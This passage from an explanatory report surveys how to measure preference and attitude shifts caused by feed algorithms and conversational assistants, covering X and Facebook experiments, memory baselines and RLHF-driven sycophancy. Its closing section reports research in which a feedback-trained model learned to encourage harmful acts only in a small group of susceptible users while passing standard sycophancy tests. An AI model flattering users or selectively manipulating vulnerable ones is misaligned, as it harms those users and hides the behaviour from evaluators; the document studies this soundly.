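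The experiment may have missed the largest changes in belief, because it could compare beliefs before and after only for films that people had not yet watched. If a recommendation convinced someone to watch a film right away, their belief about that film would drop out of the comparison. Convenience could also explain part of the gap, since a recommended film appeared on the homepage with a link to its details, whereas the survey offered no link. Recommendations raised the chance of a user visiting a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, and the beliefs of people who visited the page moved about 0.19 stars closer to the platform's prediction. Those people chose to visit, so the page may not have caused the whole change.

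The researchers kept their main conclusion in a June 2026 version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026). It finds that information matters more than bringing a film to people's attention, particularly for less experienced users.

### Separating changed beliefs from changed tastes

As with the user who discovered a cycling channel, better information about films can look like a changed preference. Suppose someone would give a Korean thriller 4.5 stars after watching it, but expects to give it only 3. They choose a familiar kind of comedy instead, which they expect to give 4. After seeing a recommendation, they expect to give the thriller 4.3, so they choose it. The recommendation has changed their choice without changing how much they would enjoy either film.

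*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an experiment on how ratings inform choices when the value of each product is fixed. Participants earned more if they chose products that suited them, and in some markets a product's value depended on the type of consumer a participant represented. Ratings helped people choose and raised their earnings when everyone shared the same ranking of products. When tastes differed, average ratings left total earnings unchanged but favoured whichever type the early ratings happened to suit. A non-personalised baseline that shows highly rated items can therefore serve some people better than others.

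To separate beliefs from tastes, researchers need an expected rating from before people try an item and an experienced rating from afterwards, with no predicted rating on display either time. If a lottery has assigned people to the system or the baseline, and everyone then watches the same film, the possible effects should leave different patterns:

| What the system changed | Expected rating | Experienced rating | Choices |
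|---|---|---|---|
| Only what people notice | Same in both groups | Same | Differ |
| Beliefs about the film | Differs | Same | May differ |
| Taste for that kind of film | Usually differs | Differs | May differ |
| Only the answer, through an anchor | Same | Same, but differs if a prediction is on display | Same |

The separation isn't perfect, because high expectations can themselves make a film more or less enjoyable. It also works only if everyone watches the film, whether or not they would have chosen it, just as a fair comparison of clicks needs a common test menu. The laboratory studies met this condition for television, but they measured only the effect of a displayed number. The MovieLens experiment recorded expectations but let people choose what to watch.

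Expected ratings are worth collecting because people know a good deal about their own tastes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared MovieLens users' expectations with the ratings they gave at least a day later. The correlation was 0.69, against 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54–0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. An expectation might anchor the later rating, so they also looked at films that users had rated years earlier but then reported as unseen. These expectations could not have influenced the earlier ratings, and the correlation was still 0.67.

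These figures come from a very selective sample. Users ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only 551 of 26,020 expectations were followed by a rating usable in the main comparison. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) also warn in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* that respondents are not typical and that their answers cover only part of the catalogue. An audit that relied on volunteers' expectations could miss the users a system affects most.

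### Short experiments and optimising systems

The television and joke studies show that a displayed prediction can move people's stated preferences just after they have watched or read something. Participants gave their ratings in the same session, so the studies can't show whether the effect lasted even a day or changed what people looked for later. Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far a system could shift people's preferences by repeatedly giving them biased recommendations, but they did not test this.

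The researchers also chose the false ratings themselves. An algorithm that maximises sales or engagement might not learn to inflate its predictions, and if it did, users might stop trusting them. MovieLens provides even less evidence about such incentives, since it sells no films and its designers built it to give helpful recommendations.

Developers often judge a recommender by how closely its predictions match users' later ratings, so anchoring could improve a system's score even without any plan to manipulate people. Suppose the system predicts 4 stars for someone who would otherwise give 3. If the 0.35-star effect from the joke study applies, the person will give 3.35 after seeing the prediction, and the measured error will fall from 1 star to 0.65, although the system has learned nothing more about the user. A platform could detect this by hiding the prediction from a random group of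 users and checking whether the error is larger for them.

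## Field experiments that switch the algorithm on or off

A field experiment can change someone's whole feed for weeks while they use the platform as usual, whereas the rating experiments changed a number on a screen and asked for an answer within minutes. Researchers randomly assign real users to the ranked feed or a non-personalised one, then survey them. The surveys have mostly been about politics, so they measure attitudes, meaning how favourably someone views a person, policy or event. Attitudes can change while preferences stay the same. For example, someone may think worse of a president after learning something new, but still value the same things and want to read the same posts.

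### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's involvement. They recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, when 76% of participants used the default, ranked "For you" feed and 24% had chosen the chronological "Following" feed. The experiment randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 did so.

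The design contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who moved to the other feed with those who stayed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, the same comparison gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows both effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more conservative attitudes or, in the last row, more use of X.

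| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing criminal investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

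Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation (warmth towards one's own party and hostility to the other). Switching it off had no statistically significant effects.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On one question, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

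Too few participants doesn't explain the lack of an effect from switching the algorithm off, since that group was three times as large as the group that switched it on. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the combined index would have fallen by 0.12. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall that large.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one also ended up similar to long-standing users of the ranked feed. For instance, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed, 40.9% among those who switched, and 41.0% among those who had always been on the ranked feed. We would expect this if the algorithm's effect builds up within weeks and then lasts, although the groups also differ in age and education.

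The experiment offers good evidence that a ranked feed can shift political attitudes, but only weak evidence that it shifts preferences. The questions about Trump and Ukraine measure attitudes, and nobody asked participants what they would like to see in their feeds. The ranking of policy areas comes closest to measuring preferences, because people had to put some issues above others. But someone whose feed is full of crime reports may rank crime higher because they now believe there is more of it, without valuing safety any more than before.

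It also can't show that X's algorithm gained anything from the shift. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which happened to favour conservative posts in the United States in 2023.

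### Accounts that people keep following

The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) reports that the asymmetry surprised the researchers, who attribute it to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed users more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and some users responded by following the accounts behind them. Among participants who shared their account names, those who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts than those who had not (by 0.17 standard deviations), particularly those of conservative activists (0.18). The number of liberal accounts they followed did not increase.

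Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds, whichever one they were using. The share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. Moving these people back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored their old feed.

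The results of switching the algorithm off fit this explanation. People saw many more posts from news outlets, both liberal and conservative, and fewer from liberal activists. The share of conservative posts didn't change significantly, and people kept following the same kinds of accounts. So if conservative posts caused the shift in attitudes, there was no reason for attitudes to shift back.

However, nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups with different histories. The attitudes could also have persisted without the follows, since someone who has come to distrust Zelensky may keep distrusting him whatever appears in their feed. The extension data are also limited, because only 599 people were running the extension at the end of the study.

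### Compliance, dropouts and the smaller group

Not everyone stayed on their assigned feed. The extension recorded 89% of its users on the assigned feed, and 85% of all participants reported complying always or most of the time. The effects in the table compare people by the feed they were assigned, so they understate the effect of using that feed. If 15% of each group used the other feed, 85% of one group and 15% of the other would have been on the ranked feed, a gap of 70 percentage points. An assignment effect of 0.12 would then imply an effect of about 0.17 (0.12 / 0.70) on people who complied.

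About 22% of people dropped out, at almost the same rate on both feeds. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7%) than those who didn't (20.9%). To check whether this could have produced the results, the researchers discarded either the most or the least conservative answers from the group with fewer dropouts, until both groups had lost the same proportion. They concluded that the dropouts made no meaningful difference.

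The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured only in people who had previously turned it off themselves. They were somewhat older than the other participants, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Random assignment makes the comparison within this group fair, but participants' starting feeds were not randomly assigned. The difference between the effects of switching on and switching off could therefore arise because the two groups react differently to the same posts.

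Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's measured characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used those characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to begin on the chronological feed, and this likelihood did not predict the size of the effect. Neither check covers unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, and they accept that these may contribute to the asymmetry.

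### Why switching off can miss an effect

Carry-over is any effect of earlier exposure that persists after a user moves to the baseline. In the gardening example, the personalised feed raised interest to 6.0, compared with 5.2 under the baseline, an induced preference shift (Δ) of 0.8. Suppose researchers recruit people who already have the personalised feed and move half of them to the baseline. Those who move still follow the gardening accounts they discovered, and after seven weeks three-quarters of the shift remains. Their interest has fallen only to 5.8, so the researchers measure a difference of 6.0 − 5.8 = 0.2 instead of 0.8.

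More generally, if a share c of the shift carries over,

effect of switching off = (1 − c) × Δ.

If c is 0.75, the study measures a quarter of the true shift, and if c is 1, it measures no shift, however large Δ is. Smaller effects also require larger samples, because the number of participants needed rises with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 16 times as many people as detecting one of 0.8, so a sample large enough to detect the full shift easily may show no significant difference.

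Switching the algorithm off is still useful for estimating what would happen to current users over the next few weeks if the platform dropped it. But like any comparison with the stepwise inaction baseline, this leaves out the effects the algorithm has already had on them.

Experiments that switch the algorithm on can also suffer from carry-over. The ranked feed was X's default, so many of the people who began on the chronological feed had probably used it before. If its effects on them had fully persisted, switching it on again would have had little effect. It did have an effect, which suggests that the earlier effects had faded, that these users had left the ranked feed early, or that the ranking had changed since, perhaps after Elon Musk bought the company. Some carry-over could still remain in their starting attitudes, in which case 0.12 would underestimate the full effect.

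Researchers could measure c directly by moving people from the baseline to the personalised feed for seven weeks, then back to the baseline for another seven. If interest in gardening rose to 6.0 and then fell back to 5.8 while a control group stayed at 5.2, c would be 0.75. They could also restore the original list of followed accounts for half of these people. If interest fell to 5.3 in that half, most of the carry-over would come from the list, which a platform can reset, rather than from a change in people's tastes, which it can't.

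### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics comes from an experiment that only switched them off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But the chronological feed did not significantly change issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

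The baseline group was still exposed to ranking. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so the experiment partly replaced one recommender with others. The researchers also suggested that participants saw posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked, and that three months may be too short.

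Gauthier and colleagues propose carry-over as a further explanation. People who had used Facebook for years had built up their friends, pages and groups with the algorithm's help, and they kept them after it was switched off. This could explain why their opinions on issues did not change. It is less convincing for affective polarisation, which did not change on X even when people switched the algorithm on, so the algorithm may simply not have affected it.

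Changing a feed can affect affective polarisation, though. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software reordered participants' feeds to show more or fewer of these posts. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

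This experiment had no non-personalised baseline, because all participants still saw a version of X's ranked feed. It shows that a certain kind of post affects attitudes, but it doesn't show that X's algorithm affects them compared with a chronological feed. Switching feeds changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds.

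The year after the results came out, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) disputed the experiment's control condition in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. They pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, meant to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The published study did not report these changes, which altered the algorithmic feed used as its control condition. The experiment therefore did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary ranking.

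Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the months after the election. The experiment had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. To see how much the changes could matter, suppose that untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed and so 5.9% of the algorithmic one. If the changes had reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, that share would have been 7.8% without them, which is 22% lower than in the chronological feed instead of 41% lower.

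That calculation is only illustrative. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, but the drop began around 3 November and so covered little more than half of the study. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The dispute is about what users saw. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they haven't shown that Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have changed them. But the finding of no effect in late 2020 applies to an unusual version of the feed, and Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Although researchers commonly register their plans before an experiment, platforms don't have to announce changes to an algorithm, and the public still doesn't know when most of these 63 changes were made.

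### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers who build their own platform know exactly what its algorithm did. Liu and colleagues made a website that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 participants. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. The balanced version of the site recommended two videos from each side of the debate, while the slanted version recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

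The slanted version made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal than the balanced version did, and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative. But someone picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because the slanted menu contained more videos from one side. Participants favoured their own side slightly more than chance under both versions. Their choices can therefore be explained without a change in preference, and there was no common test menu at the end to reveal one.

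Policy attitudes barely changed, and most comparisons showed no significant difference on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted version shifted two groups in a conservative direction: conservatives by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video by 0.05. The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so their results are evidence against large immediate effects.

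The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing participants fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became steadily more extreme, while others stayed at the same level. Both kinds had indistinguishable effects on attitudes. Moderates did respond to whether the videos were liberal or conservative, which suggests that the questions could detect persuasion.

People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues defend this length by noting that the median exposure in the persuasion experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds. But the worry about YouTube concerns months or years of use, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out effects over that long or on a small group of susceptible people. The slanted version also drew only on the last video someone had watched, whereas YouTube can use their whole history. The experiments therefore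 compare one-sided menus with balanced ones, which is different from comparing a personalised system with a non-personalised baseline.

### A recommender that learns from the experiment

Unlike the copy of YouTube, which followed fixed rules, a commercial recommender keeps learning while researchers experiment on it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and left the other users' feeds unchanged.

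The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% in the treated group and overall use by 2.18%. Engagement also stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost, so the continuing effect had to come from something the campaign had changed.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders left behind data. By their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders forced it to explore, people responded, and it went on recommending related videos. The researchers support this by tracing how the treated users' feeds changed. They regard the result as a correction because they think the demand already existed.

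The campaign may instead have created some of the demand, the same ambiguity as in the cycling example. The lottery shows that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but the experiment measured only exposure and engagement, so it can't show whether tastes changed. Showing everyone the same test menu at the end could have helped settle this.

In baseline comparisons, carry-over can occur in the recommender's record of a user, as well as in the person and their list of followed accounts. Suppose researchers show someone random videos for a month and then turn personalisation back on. The system will then have data on interests it would otherwise have missed, so its personalised feed will differ from the one before the experiment. If the person's clicks then differ from those of a control group, the cause may be a change in the person or in the system.

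Treated users' responses can also affect what the control group sees, because the recommender uses them to predict what others will like. This would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. A platform could prevent this by training separate models on the two groups' data during the experiment.

### Effects on what people post

Ranking can also change what people post, and so what a chronological feed contains. In a November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson argues that weak effects on individual beliefs can therefore coexist with serious effects on the platform as a whole. Milli and colleagues note that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not capture such changes in what people post.

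Randomly assigning users to a ranked or chronological feed cannot measure how ranking changes what people post, because those changes reach both groups. Suppose angry posts made up 10% of all posts on a platform before it introduced ranking, and rose to 20% after posters learned that anger spreads. The chronological feed now contains 20% angry posts and the ranked feed 25%, so the experiment finds a difference of 5 percentage points. Compared with a platform that had never ranked its posts, the difference is 15 points, so the experiment captures a third of ranking's effect on exposure. If attitudes or preferences responded in proportion to exposure, it would also capture a third of the shift in them.

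Clementson argues that the effect exists but doesn't estimate its size. The effect need not be harmful, since an algorithm that rewarded careful posts would improve the chronological feed too. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for a whole community, such as all the users in one country or language, and waiting for posters to adapt. Few platforms would agree to that, and comparing a handful of countries would be much less precise than comparing thousands of users.

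Supply effects and carry-over can both make a field experiment understate a system's effect on its users. A null result from switching the algorithm off is therefore compatible with a large past effect, which carry-over could hide, and with no effect at all. Telling these apart requires a different study design.

### When a gain in engagement counts as service

Platforms run far more experiments on engagement than on attitudes. Engagement results measure how well a system serves people only under several assumptions. These assumptions are easy to overlook when reading figures such as the estimate by Zielnicki and colleagues that Netflix would lose 16% of its engagement with random recommendations.

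The researchers used a model of viewing choices to simulate switching Netflix users to random recommendations; Netflix did not actually switch anyone. In the model, a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal. To estimate that bonus, the researchers assumed that the variation in recommendations left after accounting for the information the recommender had about a user and a title was as good as random. If the recommender also responded to something they had not accounted for, they would mistake some of the user's existing interest for an effect of the recommendation.

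The model was tested against an experiment in which Netflix randomly varied how prominently it recommended different categories of titles. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This is good evidence that the model can predict how current users respond to modest changes in what Netflix shows them. It is weaker evidence that the model can predict how they would respond if the whole recommendation system were replaced, and it does not show how those users developed their tastes.

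Carry-over is a problem here too, because the simulation gives random titles to people whose tastes developed under the personalised system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such people watch 100 hours with personalised recommendations and 84 with random ones. People who had only ever had random recommendations might watch 90 hours, because their tastes would have developed to suit those recommendations. In that case, 6 of the 16 hours that personalisation appears to add come from tastes that the system created. The true figure could also be above 16, for instance if years of good recommendations have taught people to find what they like without help. Netflix's data can't settle this, because they include nobody who has only ever had random recommendations.

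Finally, an increase in viewing does not show that viewers are better off. Zielnicki and colleagues treat engagement as a sign of value to Netflix because it correlates with people keeping their subscriptions. The bonus in their model covers both informing people about a title's quality and getting them to consider it, and they note that these mechanisms would have different implications for users' welfare. A viewer who finds a wonderful film and one who lets the next episode play because it is there both add to engagement. In the experiment on X, people who switched to the ranked feed used the platform more, but their reported wellbeing did not detectably change.

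## What could serve as a baseline for a conversational assistant

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT can also keep data about their users. With memory switched on, an assistant stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the language model's input. Switching memory off removes much less personalisation than making a feed chronological does.

### Why the feed method does not carry over

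A feed picks posts from a catalogue, so researchers can create a baseline by showing people posts from the same catalogue at random or in chronological order. An assistant composes each answer, so there are no existing answers to pick from at random. Text drawn at random from everything the model could write would seldom address the question, and people would soon stop using the assistant.

The user also steers the exchange. Two people who ask whether to leave their jobs may be having different conversations by the third message. So researchers can't fix what each group reads, but they can still give everyone the same test menu at the end.

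Finally, the model adapts within a single conversation, because it reads everything the user has said so far. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken view, then gave models a related question. They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 1.0% of the time with no conversation and 5.7% when the conversation came just before the question. An assistant with memory off can still adapt within a conversation, so it is only a partly non-personalised baseline.

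### The candidates

| Baseline | What the gap from an assistant with memory measures | What the gap leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Same assistant, memory off | Stored information about the user, and any instructions that come with it | Adaptation within a conversation; effects of training |
| Same assistant, generic user profile | The details of this user's profile | The effect of having any profile at all; effects of training |
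| The model before training on human feedback | Feedback training and memory together | What the model learned earlier |
| Another developer's model | Every difference between the two products | Habits that the two products share |
| Fixed text or saved search results | Conversation, tailoring and any difference in content | The effect of information found in both |
| No assistant | The assistant's total effect, including useful information | Effects of whatever people do instead |

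Turning memory off can change more than the stored information. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a five-day trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant. After the first session, when the assistant had no earlier sessions to remember, people assigned to the version with memory were 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice than those assigned to the non-personalised version. The researchers suggest this may be because only the personalised versions received instructions on how to personalise.

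A generic user profile avoids this problem by keeping the instructions and replacing only the personal details. But someone has to decide what is generic, and an "average user" with an age, a job and a country may also steer the answers. Researchers could instead give each participant's assistant the profile of another randomly chosen participant, if participants consented to this use of their data.

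A copy of the model saved just before training on human feedback can serve as a baseline for the influence of approval, because it lacks the effects of that training. In this training, people usually compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which they prefer. The assistant is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly more often. Usually only the developer has the earlier copy. It may also be a clumsier assistant, and so less persuasive for reasons unrelated to flattery.

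Anyone can use another developer's model as a baseline, but the comparison won't show behaviour that the two models share. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. Even without personal context, the share of answers that suggested no fault ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Comparing those two models would show the gap of 43 percentage points but not the 30% they have in common.

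A fixed text could serve as a baseline because it can inform people without adapting to them. Search results could too, but live results may be personalised, so researchers should save one list and show it to everyone. Reading and talking take different amounts of time and attention, so the measured gap between the assistant and either baseline will partly reflect those differences.

If the baseline is no assistant, the control group still needs something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games. Among people who answered a survey four weeks after the study ended, 62% of the players and 22% of the chatbot users said they had carried on with their task afterwards. An activity people enjoy this much could have effects of its own.

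### Six points, five points and none

Suppose researchers ask people how sure they are, on a scale from 0 to 100, that they were in the right in a recent quarrel. They then randomly assign each person an assistant with memory, the same assistant with memory off, or no assistant. In this invented example, confidence has risen a month later by 6 points with memory on, 5 points with memory off, and 0 points with no assistant.

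The induced shift is 6 − 5 = 1 point if the baseline is the assistant with memory off, and 6 points if the baseline is no assistant. An auditor who used only the non-personalised assistant as a baseline would correctly estimate the effect of memory but seriously underestimate the effect of the assistant, missing 5 of the 6 points.

The gap can be this large because an assistant can influence users without knowing them. A chronological feed removes the ranking model and most of what it has learned from people's clicks, but turning off an assistant's memory leaves its training in place. If many people have rewarded answers that took their side, the model may take every user's side, even in a first conversation.

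Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the mechanism mathematically. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. In an idealised version of feedback training, the probability of an answer y to a message x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward model's score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model originally agrees with a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and agreement scores one point more than correction. If β is 1, agreement rises to 40%. If β is 2, it rises to 65%. The user's message is enough to produce this effect, with no stored profile.

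Training on approval favours agreement only in some cases. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user expresses a false belief, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

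In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) produced a general push of this kind in an experiment. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested each trained model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts.

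The original model told 34% of the posters whom Reddit had judged at fault that they were not in the wrong. After training without validation-seekers, the figure stayed at 34–36%. Each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The models could still distinguish posters judged at fault from those who were not as well as before, but they sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the figure rose by about 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and 13 for those who made no request.

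The models had no memory of any user, so turning memory off could not have revealed this shift. Zhang and colleagues found it by comparing each trained model with the original. They measured the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a model would change people's confidence or preferences.

Over the five days of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the assistant, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it was personalised. But the trial had no group without an assistant, so it can't separate the assistant's effect from, for example, the effect of thinking about relationships every day. A 5-point rise in the invented example also need not come from flattery, since some people might have heard good reasons to think they were right.

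### Answers with and without memory

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how memory changes an assistant's answers, and related studies examine whether users like the result, but none of them measures whether users' preferences changed.

Bensal and colleagues also replaced the full conversation with notes that three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. GPT-5.2 then adopted the user's wrong moral view in 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of cases, depending on the system. On science and medical questions, the rate never exceeded 3.7%. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the extraction step, which tends to record the user's belief and drop the assistant's corrections. For one system, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% in conversations where the user accepted the correction. When the user's stored belief was right, 72–87% of initially wrong moral answers became correct.

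The size of the effect also depends on the baseline here. The worst memory system added 40.2 percentage points compared with no context, but 35.5 compared with the full conversation.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% on tests of whether stored beliefs led to unwarranted agreement, and 53% on tests of whether irrelevant memories leaked into answers. However, the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The figures therefore show that memory can cause serious failures, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

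Jain and colleagues collected context from 38 students who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave each model either a student's conversation history or a short memory profile extracted from it, and asked for advice on the ten Reddit conflicts. The table shows how often the models suggested no fault, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Change with memory profile | Change with conversation history |
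|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |

GPT 4.1 Mini's results resemble the invented example of 6 and 5. The model sided with the user about 89% of the time with a memory profile and 73% of the time without one. A test of memory alone would detect only the 16-point increase.

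Some of the changes had nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues inserted unrelated conversations as long as the real conversation history, sycophancy rose by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with the real history may have come from the length of the text. The Llama figure is less certain because the researchers excluded more than half of the unrelated conversations, which had turned its answers into gibberish. To isolate the effect of personal information, a baseline should include impersonal text of equal length.

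A model with memory switched on may not use it sensibly. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes strongly rhythmic music and asks for something to fall asleep to. When a stored preference was irrelevant to a request, GPT-5 ignored it in 12% of cases, compared with 86% for people.

Models also fail to use relevant memories. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. Each system had to recall a preference and then handle a situation where it was relevant. A judge compared the second answer with one from the same model without memory. The best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. An assistant might remember a peanut allergy and still recommend a dish with peanuts. If a trial finds no difference in outcomes between memory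 on and memory off, researchers should check whether the answers differed before concluding that personalisation has no effect.

Users don't consistently prefer answers that draw on their personal details. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, one written with access to those details and one without. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with access in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest. Automatic judges chose the answer with access considerably more often than users did, so they are a poor substitute for asking people. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

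These ratings measure satisfaction with an answer. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer without changing their views, or dislike an answer that later changes their mind. To detect such changes, researchers need trials with people, such as those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which record participants' beliefs and behaviour as well as the model's output.

### Influence aimed at a few users

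An average can also hide influence on a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, designed to be gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

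Suppose such a model moved the preferences of those 2% by 10 points and had no effect on the other 98%. The average shift would be 0.2 points, and detecting it would take 25 times as many people as detecting an average shift of 1 point. Comparing memory on with memory off might not help either, because both versions can respond to any vulnerability people reveal during the conversation.

The later experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps explain when training leads to targeting. In a second version, they told the model what each simulated user wanted. It then sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other at-fault users less often than the original model did. A model may learn to target susceptible users if it can recognise them, and may otherwise become more agreeable with everyone. Williams and colleagues had made a similar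 point about paid annotators. A model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on average.

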